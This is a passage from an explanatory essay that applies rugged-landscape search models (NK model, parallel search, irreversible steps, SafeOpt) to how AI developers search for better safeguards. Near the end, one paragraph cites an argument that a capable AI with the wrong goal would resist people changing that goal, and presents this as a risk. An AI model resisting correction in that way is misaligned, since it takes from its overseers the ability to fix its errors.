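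A developer could use the same idea in a test environment by exploring configurations that look worse and releasing only those that turn out better. The temporary losses hurt nobody in the simulation, but they could hurt people if the developer explored on the public. The method also assumes that each group can measure its own contribution separately. A content filter team may be able to count the harmful requests it blocks, but would find it harder to tell how much of the remaining harm is due to its filters and how much to the model's training.

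### A rugged landscape that is easy to climb

Until fairly recently, nobody could check whether the peaks on a large natural landscape block evolution as Wright feared. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues checked this for a small part of one gene in the bacterium *E. coli*. The gene carries the instructions for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. The team edited nine positions in the DNA, each of which can hold one of four letters, so there were 4⁹ = 262,144 possible variants. For 99.7 per cent of them, the team measured how well bacteria carrying the variant grew in the drug.

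The landscape is very rugged, with 514 peaks, about as many as a fully random landscape would have. Of these, 408 are worse than the ordinary, unedited gene, and only 74 are high. Even so, when the team simulated a million one-change searches from random starting points, 76.5 per cent reached a high peak. Those searches took between five and six steps on average. A more realistic simulation, with competing bacteria, gave 73.1 per cent. The classical view predicts that most populations would get stuck on low peaks.

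High peaks on this landscape are much easier to reach than low ones. A typical low peak can be reached by improving steps from only 28 variants, whereas a typical high peak can be reached from 93,597, or 69 per cent of the analysed landscape. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to Peak Fitness* (2023) compares the high peaks to Mount Fuji rather than the Matterhorn. They seem to be easy to reach largely because of one building block of the enzyme, the amino acid at position 27. All the high peaks have one of two chemically similar amino acids there, and 78 per cent of the searches that ended at a high peak began by acquiring one. After this first gain, almost any improving path leads somewhere good.

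This is the best single piece of evidence against pessimism about rugged landscapes, and it comes from measurements rather than random tables. But it covers only one short stretch of one gene, as Papkou and colleagues acknowledge. In a second set of simulations, searches from 21 per cent of starting points never reached a high peak. Srivastava and colleagues mention another gene, for the bacterial protein TetR, whose landscape is also rugged but easy to navigate, though they say it isn't yet clear whether such landscapes are common.

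They also warn against judging a landscape by whether good routes exist. On a fully random landscape with many choices and four settings for each, an average peak has improving routes from more than half of all configurations. A search starting from any of these could reach that peak, but it could also end at one of many others, most of them mediocre. In the *E. coli* landscape, by contrast, the average variant has about 1,200 shortest improving routes to high peaks and only two to low ones.

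### Level ground

The NK model leaves out another way round an obstacle, which is through changes that neither help nor hurt. Its random scores practically never tie, so every flip makes things better or worse. But many mutations in real organisms make no noticeable difference, and biologists call these neutral. A neutral network is a set of equally good configurations connected by single neutral changes. On a landscape with many dimensions, it works like a long, level ridge.

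A search that accepts ties as well as gains can move along the ridge and reach new neighbours. It gets stuck only if every configuration bordering the ridge is worse. Srivastava and colleagues give a formula for landscapes where each outcome has a random score. If a ridge borders on E different outcomes, the chance that it is a peak is 1/(E + 1). This is the earlier formula, 1/(N + 1), applied to the neighbours of the whole ridge instead of those of a single point. A single configuration with 20 neighbours has a 1 in 21 chance of being a peak, compared with 1 in 201 for a ridge that borders on 200 outcomes.

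One such step would have gotten the company with the biology chatbot unstuck. If it had adopted the verification scheme even though it brought no immediate gain, the strict filter would then have been a clear improvement.

On level ground, nothing shows the search which way to go. In one landscape of computer-generated body shapes, 68 per cent of simulated searches ended at a local peak, and the other 32 per cent were still going after a million steps. Srivastava and colleagues use the term "entropic traps" for the places where these searches get lost. Such traps are easier to escape than local peaks, but a developer who may have only a few dozen releases could run out of them before escaping.

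Measurement error can make a small improvement look like no change. Papkou and colleagues had little power to detect differences in growth below 5 per cent, and 11 per cent of pairs of neighbouring variants differ by less than that. When they treated these small differences as ties, simulated populations still reached the high peaks but needed more steps. Developers who can't measure small changes in safety will probably progress more slowly for the same reason.

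### When single changes are enough

One-change search is most dependable when each choice affects only a few others. It then finds good configurations in systems of any size, although it usually misses the best one. It can also do well when choices are strongly interdependent, if the landscape generally slopes towards good configurations. The Rough Mount Fuji model, another standard model in biology, adds such a slope to random scores. Srivastava and colleagues report that even a slight slope makes it highly likely that the target configuration can be reached by improving steps. Nunns and Riehl (2025), in *Accessibility of Modified NK Fitness Landscapes*, built slopes into the contribution tables of the NK model and simulated 3,000 landscapes for each setting. They found that a slope generally made the best configuration reachable from more starting points, even on landscapes with many peaks.

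In AI deployment, a general slope would mean that most safety measures help most of the time, whatever else the developer has done. This is plausible for measures like fixing a known security hole, but less plausible for measures like the chatbot company's filter, whose value depended on who could get past it.

Because neither the number of peaks nor the existence of good routes predicts how a search will do, Srivastava and colleagues propose measuring the results directly. Their "navigational ruggedness" is

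R = 1 − Σ P(peak) × (score of the peak ÷ score of the best peak)

Here P(peak) is the probability that a search ends at that peak, and the sum runs over all the peaks. R is 0 if every search finds the best configuration. From the averages in the table above, R is 0 for K = 0, about 0.03 for the ten pairs and about 0.21 for K = 19.

No developer can calculate R for a real AI system, because that requires knowing the best configuration. But a developer with a good test environment could start several searches from quite different configurations and compare their final scores. If all the scores are acceptable, the number of peaks hardly matters. If some are much lower than others, a company that has followed only one path can't tell from its steady improvement whether that path leads to one of the low scores.

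## When do large jumps do better than small steps?

A searcher stuck at a local peak can try changing several choices at once. Such a jump can succeed even when changing any one of them alone fails, because it skips the worse configurations that surround the peak. Csaszar's designer, for example, could reach the best computer by replacing all three parts at once.

It is hard to know which choices to change in a large jump. With twenty choices, 20 configurations are one change away, 1,140 are three changes away and 184,756 are ten changes away. A developer running one test a day could try every configuration one change away in three weeks, but would need about 500 years to try every configuration ten changes away.

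### Finding the right two changes

The ten pairs from the last section show how much the size of a jump matters. Suppose a search has found the best setting for nine pairs but is stuck at the second-best setting for the tenth. Flipping both choices in that pair would fix it, and of the 190 ways to flip two of the twenty choices, only that one improves the score.

The best jump here is just long enough to cross the obstacle, and a longer one does worse. If the searcher flips ten choices at random, the flips will include the right two about a quarter of the time. But they will also include eight others, which will almost always do more harm than the right two do good.

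Evolving populations can also get stuck on peaks. *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* shows that how long they take to escape depends strongly on the width of the surrounding valley, meaning the number of changes needed to cross it, and much less on its depth.

A searcher who knows which choices form pairs needs to try only ten double flips, one for each pair, instead of 190, which cuts the work by a factor of 19. A blind jump picks the changes at random, while an informed jump uses some knowledge of how the choices work together, though that knowledge doesn't have to include the answer.

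### Why blind jumps soon stop paying

In *Towards a general theory of adaptive walks on rugged landscapes*, Kauffman and Levin analyse searches that rely on blind jumps alone. They compare a landscape to the Alps, where someone who moves one metre stays at nearly the same altitude, but someone who moves 50 kilometres could end up at almost any altitude. Long jumps on a rugged landscape are therefore like independent random draws, even if neighbouring configurations have similar scores.

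With independent draws, each of the first t results is equally likely to be the best so far. The t-th result is therefore a new best with probability 1/t, and the expected number of new bests in t tries is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t

This comes to about 7.5 for 1,000 tries, counting the first result as a best. The next 1,000 tries add about 0.7, and a million tries give only about 14. These numbers don't depend on how the scores are distributed, although the size of each improvement does.

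Kauffman and Levin estimated that 1,000 tries would give about ten improvements, reasoning that the average wait doubles after each one. Krug and Jain point out in *Breaking records in the evolutionary race* that the average wait for the next improvement is infinite. A best result found at try t has an even chance of still being the best at try 2t, a one in ten chance at try 10t and a one in a hundred chance at try 100t, and these rare but very long waits make the average infinite. The number of improvements actually grows with the natural logarithm of the number of tries, which is about 30 per cent slower than Kauffman and Levin thought.

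Their own experiment fits the correction fairly well. They used the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, with 100 cities. Their program kept the best route so far and compared it with completely random ones. It found about 0.8 improvements for each doubling of the number of rounds, while their formula predicts 1 and the corrected formula predicts 0.69.

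Blind jumps are still useful at first. On the fully random landscape with twenty choices, a search that stops at a score of 0.63 would need about 45 random tries, on average, to find something better. From a score of 0.70, it would need more than a thousand.

Blind jumps are less useful in large systems. Kauffman and Levin simulated networks of genes that switch one another on and off, and searched for one with a particular pattern of active genes. In each round they rewired half the connections in 19 copies of the best network and kept the best result. About 50 per cent of the genes would match the target pattern by chance. After 100 rounds, 88 per cent matched in networks of 20 genes, but only 67 per cent matched in networks of 100.

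Kauffman and Levin also compared jumps of different sizes on the travelling salesman problem, where the smallest change swaps two cities in the route. Single swaps improved the route quickly, but the improvements soon stopped. Two or three swaps at a time kept finding better routes for longer, but four did worse than three, and completely random routes did worse still. Kauffman and Levin's explanation is that a long jump throws away what the search has already found, so a search that has reached a good hill does better to climb it than to jump away.

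### How far should a search jump?

The best search distance depends on how good the current configuration is. In *Optimal Search on a Technology Landscape* (1998), Kauffman, Lobo and Macready studied a firm looking for better ways to make its product. They concluded that the firm should search far from its current methods if they are poor or average, and close to them if they are good. Their patent application, *Method for optimal search on a technology landscape* (2001), describes the simulations in detail.

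The simulated firm has 100 operations with two settings each. The program started from configurations scoring near 0.35, 0.50 and 0.70, and sampled 5,000 configurations at every distance from 1 to 100 changes. It then estimated how much the firm would gain by trying six configurations at a given distance and taking the best. From an average start of 0.50, the best distance was about 50 changes when the operations didn't interact, about five when each contribution depended on roughly five operations, and even fewer when it depended on eleven. From a high start, the best distance was always very short. The trend is more reliable than the exact distances, because each estimate comes from a single starting configuration.

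The figure of 50 is surprising, since a landscape without interactions has no local peaks to escape. The long jump does better there only because it changes the score more. A single flip typically changes the score by about 0.004, while fifty random flips change it by about 0.02, up or down. With six tries, the firm will probably find a jump that raises the score.

But the best first move may not be the best plan over many tests. If the firm has 100 tests instead of six, it can test each operation once, keep the improvements and reach an average score of 0.67. The best of 100 random configurations would score about 0.55. Small steps do better on a smooth landscape because each step builds on earlier gains, while each random jump starts over.

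Kauffman and colleagues also give formulas for the trade-off. They measure scores in standard deviations above the average, and write ρ for the correlation between the scores of configurations one change apart. If the current score is z, a configuration d changes away has an expected score of z × ρᵈ and a variance of 1 − ρ²ᵈ. As d grows, the expected score falls towards the average and the outcome becomes less certain.

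The table applies these formulas to a landscape with ρ = 0.9, as with twenty choices and K = 1. It shows the expected gain from one try, in standard deviations, for a searcher who can reject a bad result without any loss.

| Current score | 1 change | 3 changes | 10 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 1 above average | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 2 above average | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
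| 3 above average | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

From an average start, the ten-change jump gains most, but from two standard deviations above average, a single change is best. Scores vary more after a long jump, which helps a poor configuration, but a good one loses more by falling back towards the average than it gains from the extra variation. On a fully random landscape, where ρ is 0, distance makes no difference because even a neighbour's score is independent of the current one.

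The formulas also allow for cost. If each additional change makes a try more expensive, the firm should jump less far. For each distance, Kauffman and colleagues calculate a break-even score. If the firm's current score is above it, a try at that distance isn't worth the cost. The firm should search at the distance with the highest break-even score, and stop once its own score is higher than all of them.

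They suggest that this pattern might explain the history of bicycles and aircraft, where a period of wildly different designs gave way to small refinements. It also shows why blind jumps are a poor way out of a trap in AI deployment. A deployed system whose developers have spent years improving it is probably far better than a random arrangement of the same safeguards, but it may still not be safe enough. If it is stuck at a peak, no single change will improve it, and a blind jump will probably make it worse because the peak is well above average. Only a jump that uses some information has much chance of finding a better arrangement.

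### Copying what worked elsewhere

Another organisation's success is one source of information. Ornstein, Hammond and colleagues (2020) used the NK model in *Rugged landscapes* to study when public health agencies should improve their own programmes through small tests and when they should adopt a programme that has worked elsewhere. In one survey they cite, 37 per cent of staff working on chronic disease prevention in US state health departments said their departments had dropped programmes backed by evidence.

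Their example of interdependence is a scheme that gives egg-laying hens to poor rural families to improve their diet. The hens do little good unless the families can also vaccinate them, protect them from predators and grow grain to feed them. An agency that tested the hens alone might reasonably conclude that the scheme doesn't work.

Each simulated agency starts with a random programme, which consists of N yes-or-no decisions, and has 100 periods to improve it. The agencies can use three methods:

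- **Small tests.** The agency uses one-change search, which health services call Plan-Do-Study-Act.
- **Copying a package.** The agency drops its own programme and adopts the best one that any other agency has found.
- **Copying the common parts.** The agency compares several successful programmes, adopts the decisions they share and leaves its other decisions alone.

The model also includes differences between places. A programme's value at a particular agency is

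f(D) = S × f_L(D) + (1 − S) × f_G(D)

where D is the programme, f_G is a landscape that all the agencies share and f_L is the agency's own. If S is 0, a programme works equally well everywhere. If S is 1, success in one place says nothing about success in another. Ornstein and colleagues ran the simulation 50 times for each combination of settings.

When K = 0, every agency found the best programme through small tests alone. As K rose, more agencies got stuck, and at the maximum K nearly all of them missed the best programme. In that case, agencies that sometimes copied a package did much better than those that relied only on small tests. Copying lets an agency stuck at a local peak make a long jump to a configuration that someone has already tested.

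But agencies that copied too much also did worse. They all adopted the same programme early and stopped exploring, so the whole group could settle on one mediocre peak. The best results came when some agencies kept improving their own programmes, which gave the others something better to copy. These results are for ten decisions and S = 0.

When the agencies' circumstances differed, copying the parts that successful programmes shared worked better than copying a whole package, and combining this with small tests worked best. A decision that appears in several successful programmes is more likely to be good everywhere, while the best single programme may depend on local conditions. When S was 0, however, copying the shared parts did worse than copying the whole package.

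The chatbot company's problem suggests one danger of copying in parts. Suppose two rival services both use a strict filter, but one verifies researchers through their universities and the other through a professional register. A company that copied only what they share would get the filter but no verification, and would lock out every researcher.

Copying is easier in the model than in reality. The agencies know exactly how good each programme is and copy it without mistakes, and with ten decisions there are only 1,024 programmes to search. Real companies may keep the details of their safeguards secret, and their published results may leave out failures. Copying also requires someone else to have solved the problem already, so it could help a company catch up with the safest developer but wouldn't help the safest developer work out what to do next.

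### When to start looking

A searcher also needs a rule to decide when its current configuration is no longer good enough. In *Signposts for Problemistic Search*, Zeijen, Romagnoli and Marengo (2025) simulated firms that start searching when their performance falls below an aspiration level and refuse any change that would take them below a survival level. Both levels depend on how other firms perform. For example, a firm might aim for the top quarter and refuse to fall into the bottom quarter.

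The firms still change one choice at a time. If a single change would reach the aspiration level, the firm makes it. Otherwise it picks at random among the changes that keep it above the survival level, even if its performance drops. A series of small changes, some of which lower its performance, can therefore take a firm as far as a long jump would.

In averages over 10,000 simulated landscapes, a firm's performance depended largely on its aspiration level early on and on its survival level in the long run. All firms that tolerated almost any temporary loss eventually found the best configuration, even those with modest aspirations, because the standard rose as their rivals improved. Firms that demanded top performance but accepted hardly any losses did worst. Tolerating losses also helped at K = 7, the highest complexity in the comparison, but it took longer.

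Competition changed the result in another simulation, where 90 firms with different limits searched together and five dropped out each period, with the weakest most at risk. Firms that tolerated large losses often failed before they found anything better. The most successful firms aimed for the top quarter and avoided the bottom quarter. When only one firm dropped out per period, the most tolerant and least ambitious firms won, but only after about 500 periods.

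Zeijen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of BlackBerry, whose phones had physical keyboards. After the iPhone appeared, the company added a clickable screen and an app store but kept the keyboard because it expected to lose too much by dropping it. They argue that this reluctance to accept a temporary loss kept the company in the wrong part of the landscape.

AI companies under similar pressure may also reject redesigns that would make their products worse for a while. But comparison with rivals is a poor way for a developer to decide whether to look for better safeguards, because a developer in the top quarter would stop looking even if every company's safeguards were inadequate. A fixed minimum for safety avoids this problem, provided the developer can measure whether it has met it.

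### Jumps in AI deployment

A new model architecture, a wholly redesigned safety system and a new legal regime would each change many choices at once. Engineers and lawmakers have reasons for what they propose, so the formula for random draws underestimates how well such changes are likely to do. But a designer may know that each new part works on its own without knowing how the parts will work together. In the NK model, knowing about each part separately is enough only when K = 0, meaning that no part's contribution depends on the other parts.

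Developers can get some of the missing information by testing combinations. If a system has twenty safeguards that can each be on or off, they could test all 190 pairs of changes, and perhaps all 1,140 sets of three if the tests are cheap and automatic. Such tests would have found the chatbot company's solution. Developers can't test all the larger combinations, so for those they need a theory about which safeguards affect one another, or evidence from somebody who has already tried a similar design.

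Whether the developer makes the jump in a test environment or in real deployment matters just as much. The gains in the table assume that the searcher can discard a bad result without harm, which is roughly true in testing. In deployment, the developer can't discard bad results, so the expected result is the average over all outcomes, including failures that may be impossible to undo. On the same landscape, starting from a score two standard deviations above average, one random change lowers the score by 0.2 on average, and ten random changes lower it by 1.3.

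The three kinds of jump differ in how much testing they allow. A developer can train a small model with a new architecture and study it before building a large one, although some problems may appear only in the large model. It can also run a redesigned safety system on the same requests as the old one and compare their decisions, while acting only on the old system's decisions. This would show which requests the new system blocks, but not how attackers would adapt once it replaced the old one.

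A legal regime is the hardest to test, because much of its effect comes from people knowing that it applies to them. Governments can run a pilot in one industry or study another country's law, but both methods introduce the differences between places that Ornstein and colleagues represent by S. Governments also get very few tries. If a government enacted ten unrelated regimes in turn, it could expect only about two of the last nine to be better than all the regimes before them.

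Even a successful jump leaves the developer knowing less about its system. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation between the old score and the new one is about 0.35 after ten changes, so the developer can predict little about the new configuration from years of experience with the old one. It can make up for this by keeping the release small even when the design change is large. For example, it could redesign the whole safety system in a test environment and then give the new version to a few users at first.

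## Does trying more options at once help?

A developer can search more widely by examining more neighbours before each move, as when a company tests twenty possible changes to its chatbot and adopts the best one. Several developers can also search at once from different starting points, as when ten companies each design a chatbot in their own way. Of the two, only separate searches can get round a local peak, and they lose much of their value if the developers copy one another.

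### Choosing the next step more carefully

In the example of ten pairs from earlier sections, a search that accepts the first improvement it finds ends at the best configuration 16 per cent of the time. Comparing all twenty neighbours at each step and moving to the best one raises this to 42 per cent. The gain comes from pairs that have two peaks and start at neither. One flip leads to the higher peak and the other to the lower, and a searcher who has compared them will choose the higher.

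No choice of improving steps can further raise the share of starting points that reach the best configuration, because the rest have no improving route to it. Testing all twenty neighbours would only confirm that the search was stuck.

Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023), in *Mendelian explorations*, simulated searchers on landscapes with twelve choices. When each choice's contribution to the score depended on seven other choices, searchers who accepted only improvements soon stopped at a local peak, while those who occasionally accepted a small loss kept climbing slowly. The more interdependent the choices were, the more often a step down led to a configuration better than the original. Searchers who rank neighbours only by score will reject those steps, however many neighbours they examine.

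### When more exploration backfires

In an organisation with several levels, examining more options can even reduce the variety that the organisation tries. Siggelkow and Rivkin (2006) showed in *When exploration backfires* that this can happen when the best choice in one department depends on choices in another. Rivkin and Siggelkow (2006) explain how this happens in *Organizing to Strategize in the Face of Interactions*.

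Their simulated firm makes eight fully interdependent choices, and two managers control four each. In each period, a manager examines between one and four single changes and ranks them by their effect on the manager's own department. The manager then sends the chief executive the two best options, which may include changing nothing. The chief executive adopts whichever combination is best for the whole firm.

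A manager who examines all four changes may find that two help the department and two hurt it. The chief executive will then see only the two helpful ones in every period, even if one of the others would be better for the firm. A manager who examines just one randomly chosen change has to send the chief executive both that change and the option of changing nothing, so over time the chief executive sees all four changes.

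Over 200 periods on each of 1,000 landscapes, firms whose managers examined one change at a time tried about twice as many configurations, got stuck less easily and reached higher scores than firms whose managers examined all four. Examining more lowered scores only modestly, with every average between 86 and 92 per cent of the best possible score. In other versions of the simulation, an intermediate amount of exploration worked best. Examining more did no harm if the departments didn't affect each other, or if managers had to pass on everything they examined, which Rivkin and Siggelkow consider unrealistic.

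Rivkin and Siggelkow also describe a computing firm that let its departments explore more freely, but senior managers rejected many of the resulting proposals. When the firm later made departments cut their lists of projects by a third, the rate of new product launches rose by 150 per cent. One firm's experience can't show that the kind of filtering seen in the simulation caused the increase.

An AI company could filter options in the same way when it proposes safeguards to a regulator. If it tests fifty arrangements and submits the two that best suit its business, the regulator may never hear of one that would have been safer for everyone. Testing more arrangements would help the company, but it would also let the company leave out more of the ones it disliked.

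### Starting from several places

Suppose a single search has a 10 per cent chance of reaching an acceptable configuration. The chance that at least one of ten independent searches succeeds is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. It takes 22 searches to raise this to 90 per cent. On the fully random landscape with twenty choices, where only about 3 per cent of searches reach a score of 0.70, at least one of ten searches would succeed about 26 per cent of the time.

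Separate searches help because each can end at a different peak. No searcher has to accept a loss or know how to escape a peak. But the searches must start at different points or make their changes in different orders, since identical searches would all stop at the same place.

The best strategy for one searcher may not be best for a group. In *The Value of Moderate Obsession*, Winter, Cattani and Dorsch simulated firms searching a computer-generated terrain rather than an NK landscape. Each firm had a fixed idea of the direction in which better solutions lay, and did best by giving this idea moderate weight while also paying attention to the results of nearby moves. Winter and colleagues point out that society may depend mainly on the best solution anyone finds, so it could benefit from a varied group of stubborn searchers even if stubbornness is a poor strategy for most of them.

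Safety often depends on more than the best solution, however. If each of ten developers has a 10 per cent chance of finding acceptable safeguards, on average only one will. The other nine will keep running inadequate systems until somebody recognises the successful design and they adopt it.

### How copying reduces variety

Copying too early destroys the variety that makes parallel search useful, as it did among the simulated health agencies in the last section. To study this, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated 100 searchers on landscapes with twenty choices and K = 5 in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). In each round, a searcher copies the best configuration among the searchers it is connected to if that configuration beats its own. Otherwise, it tries flipping one choice and keeps any improvement.

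If everyone is connected to everyone else, 99 of the 100 searchers copy the best starting configuration in the first round. The group then works much like a single searcher who examines nearly all twenty neighbouring configurations before each move. If the searchers stand in a line and see only the people next to them, a configuration can spread only one place in each direction per round. After ten rounds, it has reached at most 21 people, and the others are still exploring elsewhere.

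Lazer and Friedman found that well-connected groups did better at first but worse in the long run. Over intermediate periods, moderately connected groups did best. The long-run disadvantage occurred only on complex problems, not on landscapes with a single peak.

How much copying lowers the earlier odds depends on how many independent searches remain. If ten searchers copy one another so closely that they amount to only five independent searches, the chance of at least one success falls from 65 to 41 per cent. It falls to 19 per cent with two searches and back to 10 per cent with one. These figures slightly overstate the loss, since a group that copies its best member early gets a better start than a typical lone searcher.

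Winter Mason and Duncan Watts's *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012) reports a different result from an experiment in which groups of 16 people searched for high scores on a hidden landscape. The groups that could spread information quickly did better, even though the landscape had features that were supposed to favour slower communication. The two results may not conflict, because the games were fairly short and good communication also helps early on in Lazer and Friedman's simulation. But the experiment is a reason not to assume that isolation generally helps.

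Exploring separately first and combining the results later may be a good compromise. In another of their simulations, Rivkin and Siggelkow let two departments pursue their own interests for 50 periods, then judged every change by its effect on the whole firm. This firm did better than both a firm that kept its departments separate throughout and one that never separated them. Starting separately didn't help firms that were already close to the best configuration. The simulation also modeled departments rather than competitors.

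### Picking winners too early

Variety can also disappear because some searchers don't survive long enough to succeed. Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, simulated populations of 200 organisations, each with twenty choices divided between two departments. They compared four ways of searching:

- **Testing first.** The organisation tests a change before adopting it and judges the change by the total score.
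- **Learning by doing.** The organisation has to adopt a change to discover its effect, and reverses it in the next period if the score has fallen.
- **Departments in parallel.** Each department tests changes and judges them only by its own results.
- **One department at a time.** The organisation improves one department for about 30 periods before starting on the other.

Without competition, all four methods reached the same average score of 0.69 after 100 periods. Levinthal and Posen then added selection: an organisation's chance of surviving each period depended on how its current score compared with the leader's. In the harshest version, about ten of the 200 organisations survived to the end.

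If every organisation had been able to continue, between 65 and 77 per cent of the survivors would not have been among the highest scorers. A random choice of survivors would have been wrong about 95 per cent of the time. Selection therefore picked out some good organisations, but it removed most of the best ones before they had shown what they could achieve.

Early scores predicted final scores poorly. The correlation between the score in period 15 and the final score was 0.52 for organisations that tested changes first, 0.36 for those that learned by doing, and 0.27 for those that improved one department at a time. When organisations in this last group started work on the second department, they changed the value of the choices they had already made in the first.

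Selecting once, in period 15, led to more mistakes than selecting continuously. Considering scores from the previous twenty periods as well as current scores made mistakes more common for three of the four methods, because the old scores were for configurations that the organisations had since improved.

Selection also favoured predictable methods over equally good but less predictable ones. Organisations that tested first made up 63 per cent of the survivors when they competed under harsh selection with organisations that learned by doing, although both would have done equally well without it. This reduced average performance only slightly. When Levinthal and Posen ran the two groups separately, the survivors' average scores differed by less than 0.005. The loss could matter more if only a few organisations were heading for an acceptable result.

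Customers and investors may likewise drive an AI developer out of business before its redesigned safeguards have had time to improve results. The simulation may understate this problem, because the score that determines which organisations survive is also the one later used to evaluate them. AI companies, by contrast, survive largely by selling useful products and raising money, neither of which directly measures safety.

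### How independent are AI developers?

Several AI laboratories with different safety methods could act as parallel searches. So could different release policies, such as hosted access or published weights, and different national laws. If one approach fails in a limited way, laboratories and governments using other approaches can learn from it.

In practice, AI developers have a lot in common. Nearly all leading language models are based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. That year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published work on training AI systems with human preferences, and other companies later adopted similar methods. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Developers also use many of the same public benchmarks, so several companies could overlook the same danger if a benchmark doesn't detect it.

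Commercial pressure also pushes companies in the same direction. If customers reward faster and more capable models, even companies with different views on safety may make similar compromises. Governments copy one another, and many countries have modelled their privacy laws on the European Union's. A company that sells worldwide may prefer to follow one set of rules everywhere, which leaves fewer differences to learn from.

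The number of companies is therefore a poor measure of the number of independent searches. Five laboratories that use the same training method and safety tests may have little more variety than one. A sixth that tried a substantially different method could add more variety than the first five gain by copying one another.

### When one failure harms everyone

The simulations are less comparable to AI deployment when failures are severe. If one of Levinthal and Posen's organisations fails, it disappears and the others carry on searching. A severe enough AI failure could harm everyone, including developers that had made no mistake and people who had never used the system. National borders give little protection, because a model that one country allows its companies to publish can spread to all the others.

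Suppose that each deployment step has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a shared catastrophe. One developer that takes 100 steps avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. Five developers that each take 100 steps take 500 steps in total, and the chance that none causes a catastrophe is about 61 per cent.

The table combines these figures with the earlier assumption that each independent search has a 10 per cent chance of success. All the numbers are illustrative.

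| | Someone finds an acceptable configuration, leaving aside catastrophe | No shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, 100 steps | 10% | 90% |
| Five independent developers, 100 steps each | 41% | 61% |
| Five developers with the same methods but separate accidents, 100 steps each | 10% | 61% |
| Five independent developers, 20 steps each, if 20 are enough | 41% | 90% |

The third case is the worst, because society takes on the risk of five developers but gets no more variety than one would provide. This could happen if all five used the same safeguards but each had its own chance of losing control of a system or letting someone steal the weights. If the danger came from a flaw in the shared design, the first release might reveal it, and the other four would add less risk than the table suggests.

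Whether five independent developers are better than one depends on how bad a catastrophe is. Suppose avoiding catastrophe and finding an acceptable configuration is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −L, and any other outcome is worth 0. Five developers have a 25 per cent chance of the good outcome, compared with 9 per cent for one, but they raise the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 39 per cent. They do better on average only if L is below about 0.5, meaning a catastrophe is less than about half as bad as success is good. Few people would think this true of a catastrophe that killed everyone.

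If the risk per step is only 0.01 per cent, five developers are better as long as L is below about 7.5. For ordinary software faults, which harm some users and can be fixed by the company, the benefits of variety will usually outweigh the extra risk. But competition could raise the risk of each step by leaving less time for checks, which would make five developers more dangerous than this calculation implies.

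Exposure depends on the total number of risky steps, so in this model five developers taking 20 steps each are no more dangerous than one taking 100. Shorter searches may also lose little on a very rugged landscape, where a search soon stops anyway. Variety is therefore most useful in tests that can't cause a shared catastrophe. Five teams could build different safeguards, try them on contained systems, and release only the design that did best.

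Developers can also share warnings without copying one another's designs. If one finds that a safeguard fails under a certain attack, the others can check their own systems for the same weakness. They avoid repeating a dangerous mistake and keep more variety than they would by adopting the leader's whole system.

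## What if a wrong step cannot be undone?

A searcher in the standard NK model can examine a terrible configuration, reject it and keep searching. But some steps in AI deployment can't be undone. An irreversible failure ends the search, however many good steps came before it, so the number of steps matters as well as their quality.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each step has a 1 per cent chance of irreversible failure. The chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. One big jump with a 20 per cent chance of ruin has an 80 per cent chance of survival, so the 100 steps are much more dangerous in total, even though each has only a twentieth of the jump's risk. The steps are the safer choice only if the risk per step, p, is below about 0.22 per cent, which is the value at which (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ equals 0.8.

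Real steps differ in risk. If the risks are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

When the risk of each step is small, the overall chance of ruin depends almost entirely on the sum of those risks. Taking ninety-nine harmless steps and one with a 20 per cent chance of ruin is exactly as dangerous as making a single jump with a 20 per cent chance of ruin.

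Learning can make later steps safer. If the first step has a 1 per cent risk and each step teaches the developer enough to cut the next risk by a twentieth, the developer has an 82 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. But later systems are also more powerful, which can increase the risk. If the risk starts at only 0.1 per cent and grows by 3 per cent of its value at each step, the chance of surviving 100 steps is 54 per cent.

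Being able to undo a failure helps as much as preventing it. If a developer can reverse nine failures out of ten, a 1 per cent risk of failure becomes a 0.1 per cent risk of irreversible failure, and the chance of surviving 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent. But a bad step may also break the means of undoing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, gives an example in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). NASA built its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio, so engineers could fix problems from Earth. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. It overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another update.

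An AI system might also resist correction. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that a capable AI with the wrong goal would try to stop people from changing that goal, because the change would make the original goal harder to achieve. If so, developers could lose the ability to reverse their errors when those errors are most serious.

A clean record is weak evidence about risks this small. Even if every step carried a 3 per cent risk of disaster, about one developer in twenty would get through 100 steps without one. A developer would need about 1,340 steps without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident, from its record alone, that the risk per step was below 0.22 per cent. It needs some other reason to believe the next step is safe.

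### Exploring only where it is safe

Engineers have the same problem when they tune a robot, since a bad setting can wreck it. In 2015 Yanan Sui and colleagues published SafeOpt, a search method that tests only settings it can show to be safe. It needs a safety threshold h, at least one configuration known to be safe, and a limit L on how much one change can lower the score. If a configuration scores f, then any configuration d changes away scores at least f − L × d. The searcher can therefore certify every configuration up to

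(f − h) / L

changes away, rounded down, without testing it.

With f = 0.8, h = 0.5 and L = 0.1, this comes to three changes. On a landscape with twenty choices, the searcher can then certify 1,350 configurations from a single score. With L = 0.4, the searcher can't certify any.

In the NK model, interdependence shrinks the safe region. If each choice affects exactly K + 1 of the twenty contributions, one flip can lower the score by at most (K + 1)/20.

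| K | L | Changes certified from a score of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 19 | 1 | 0 |

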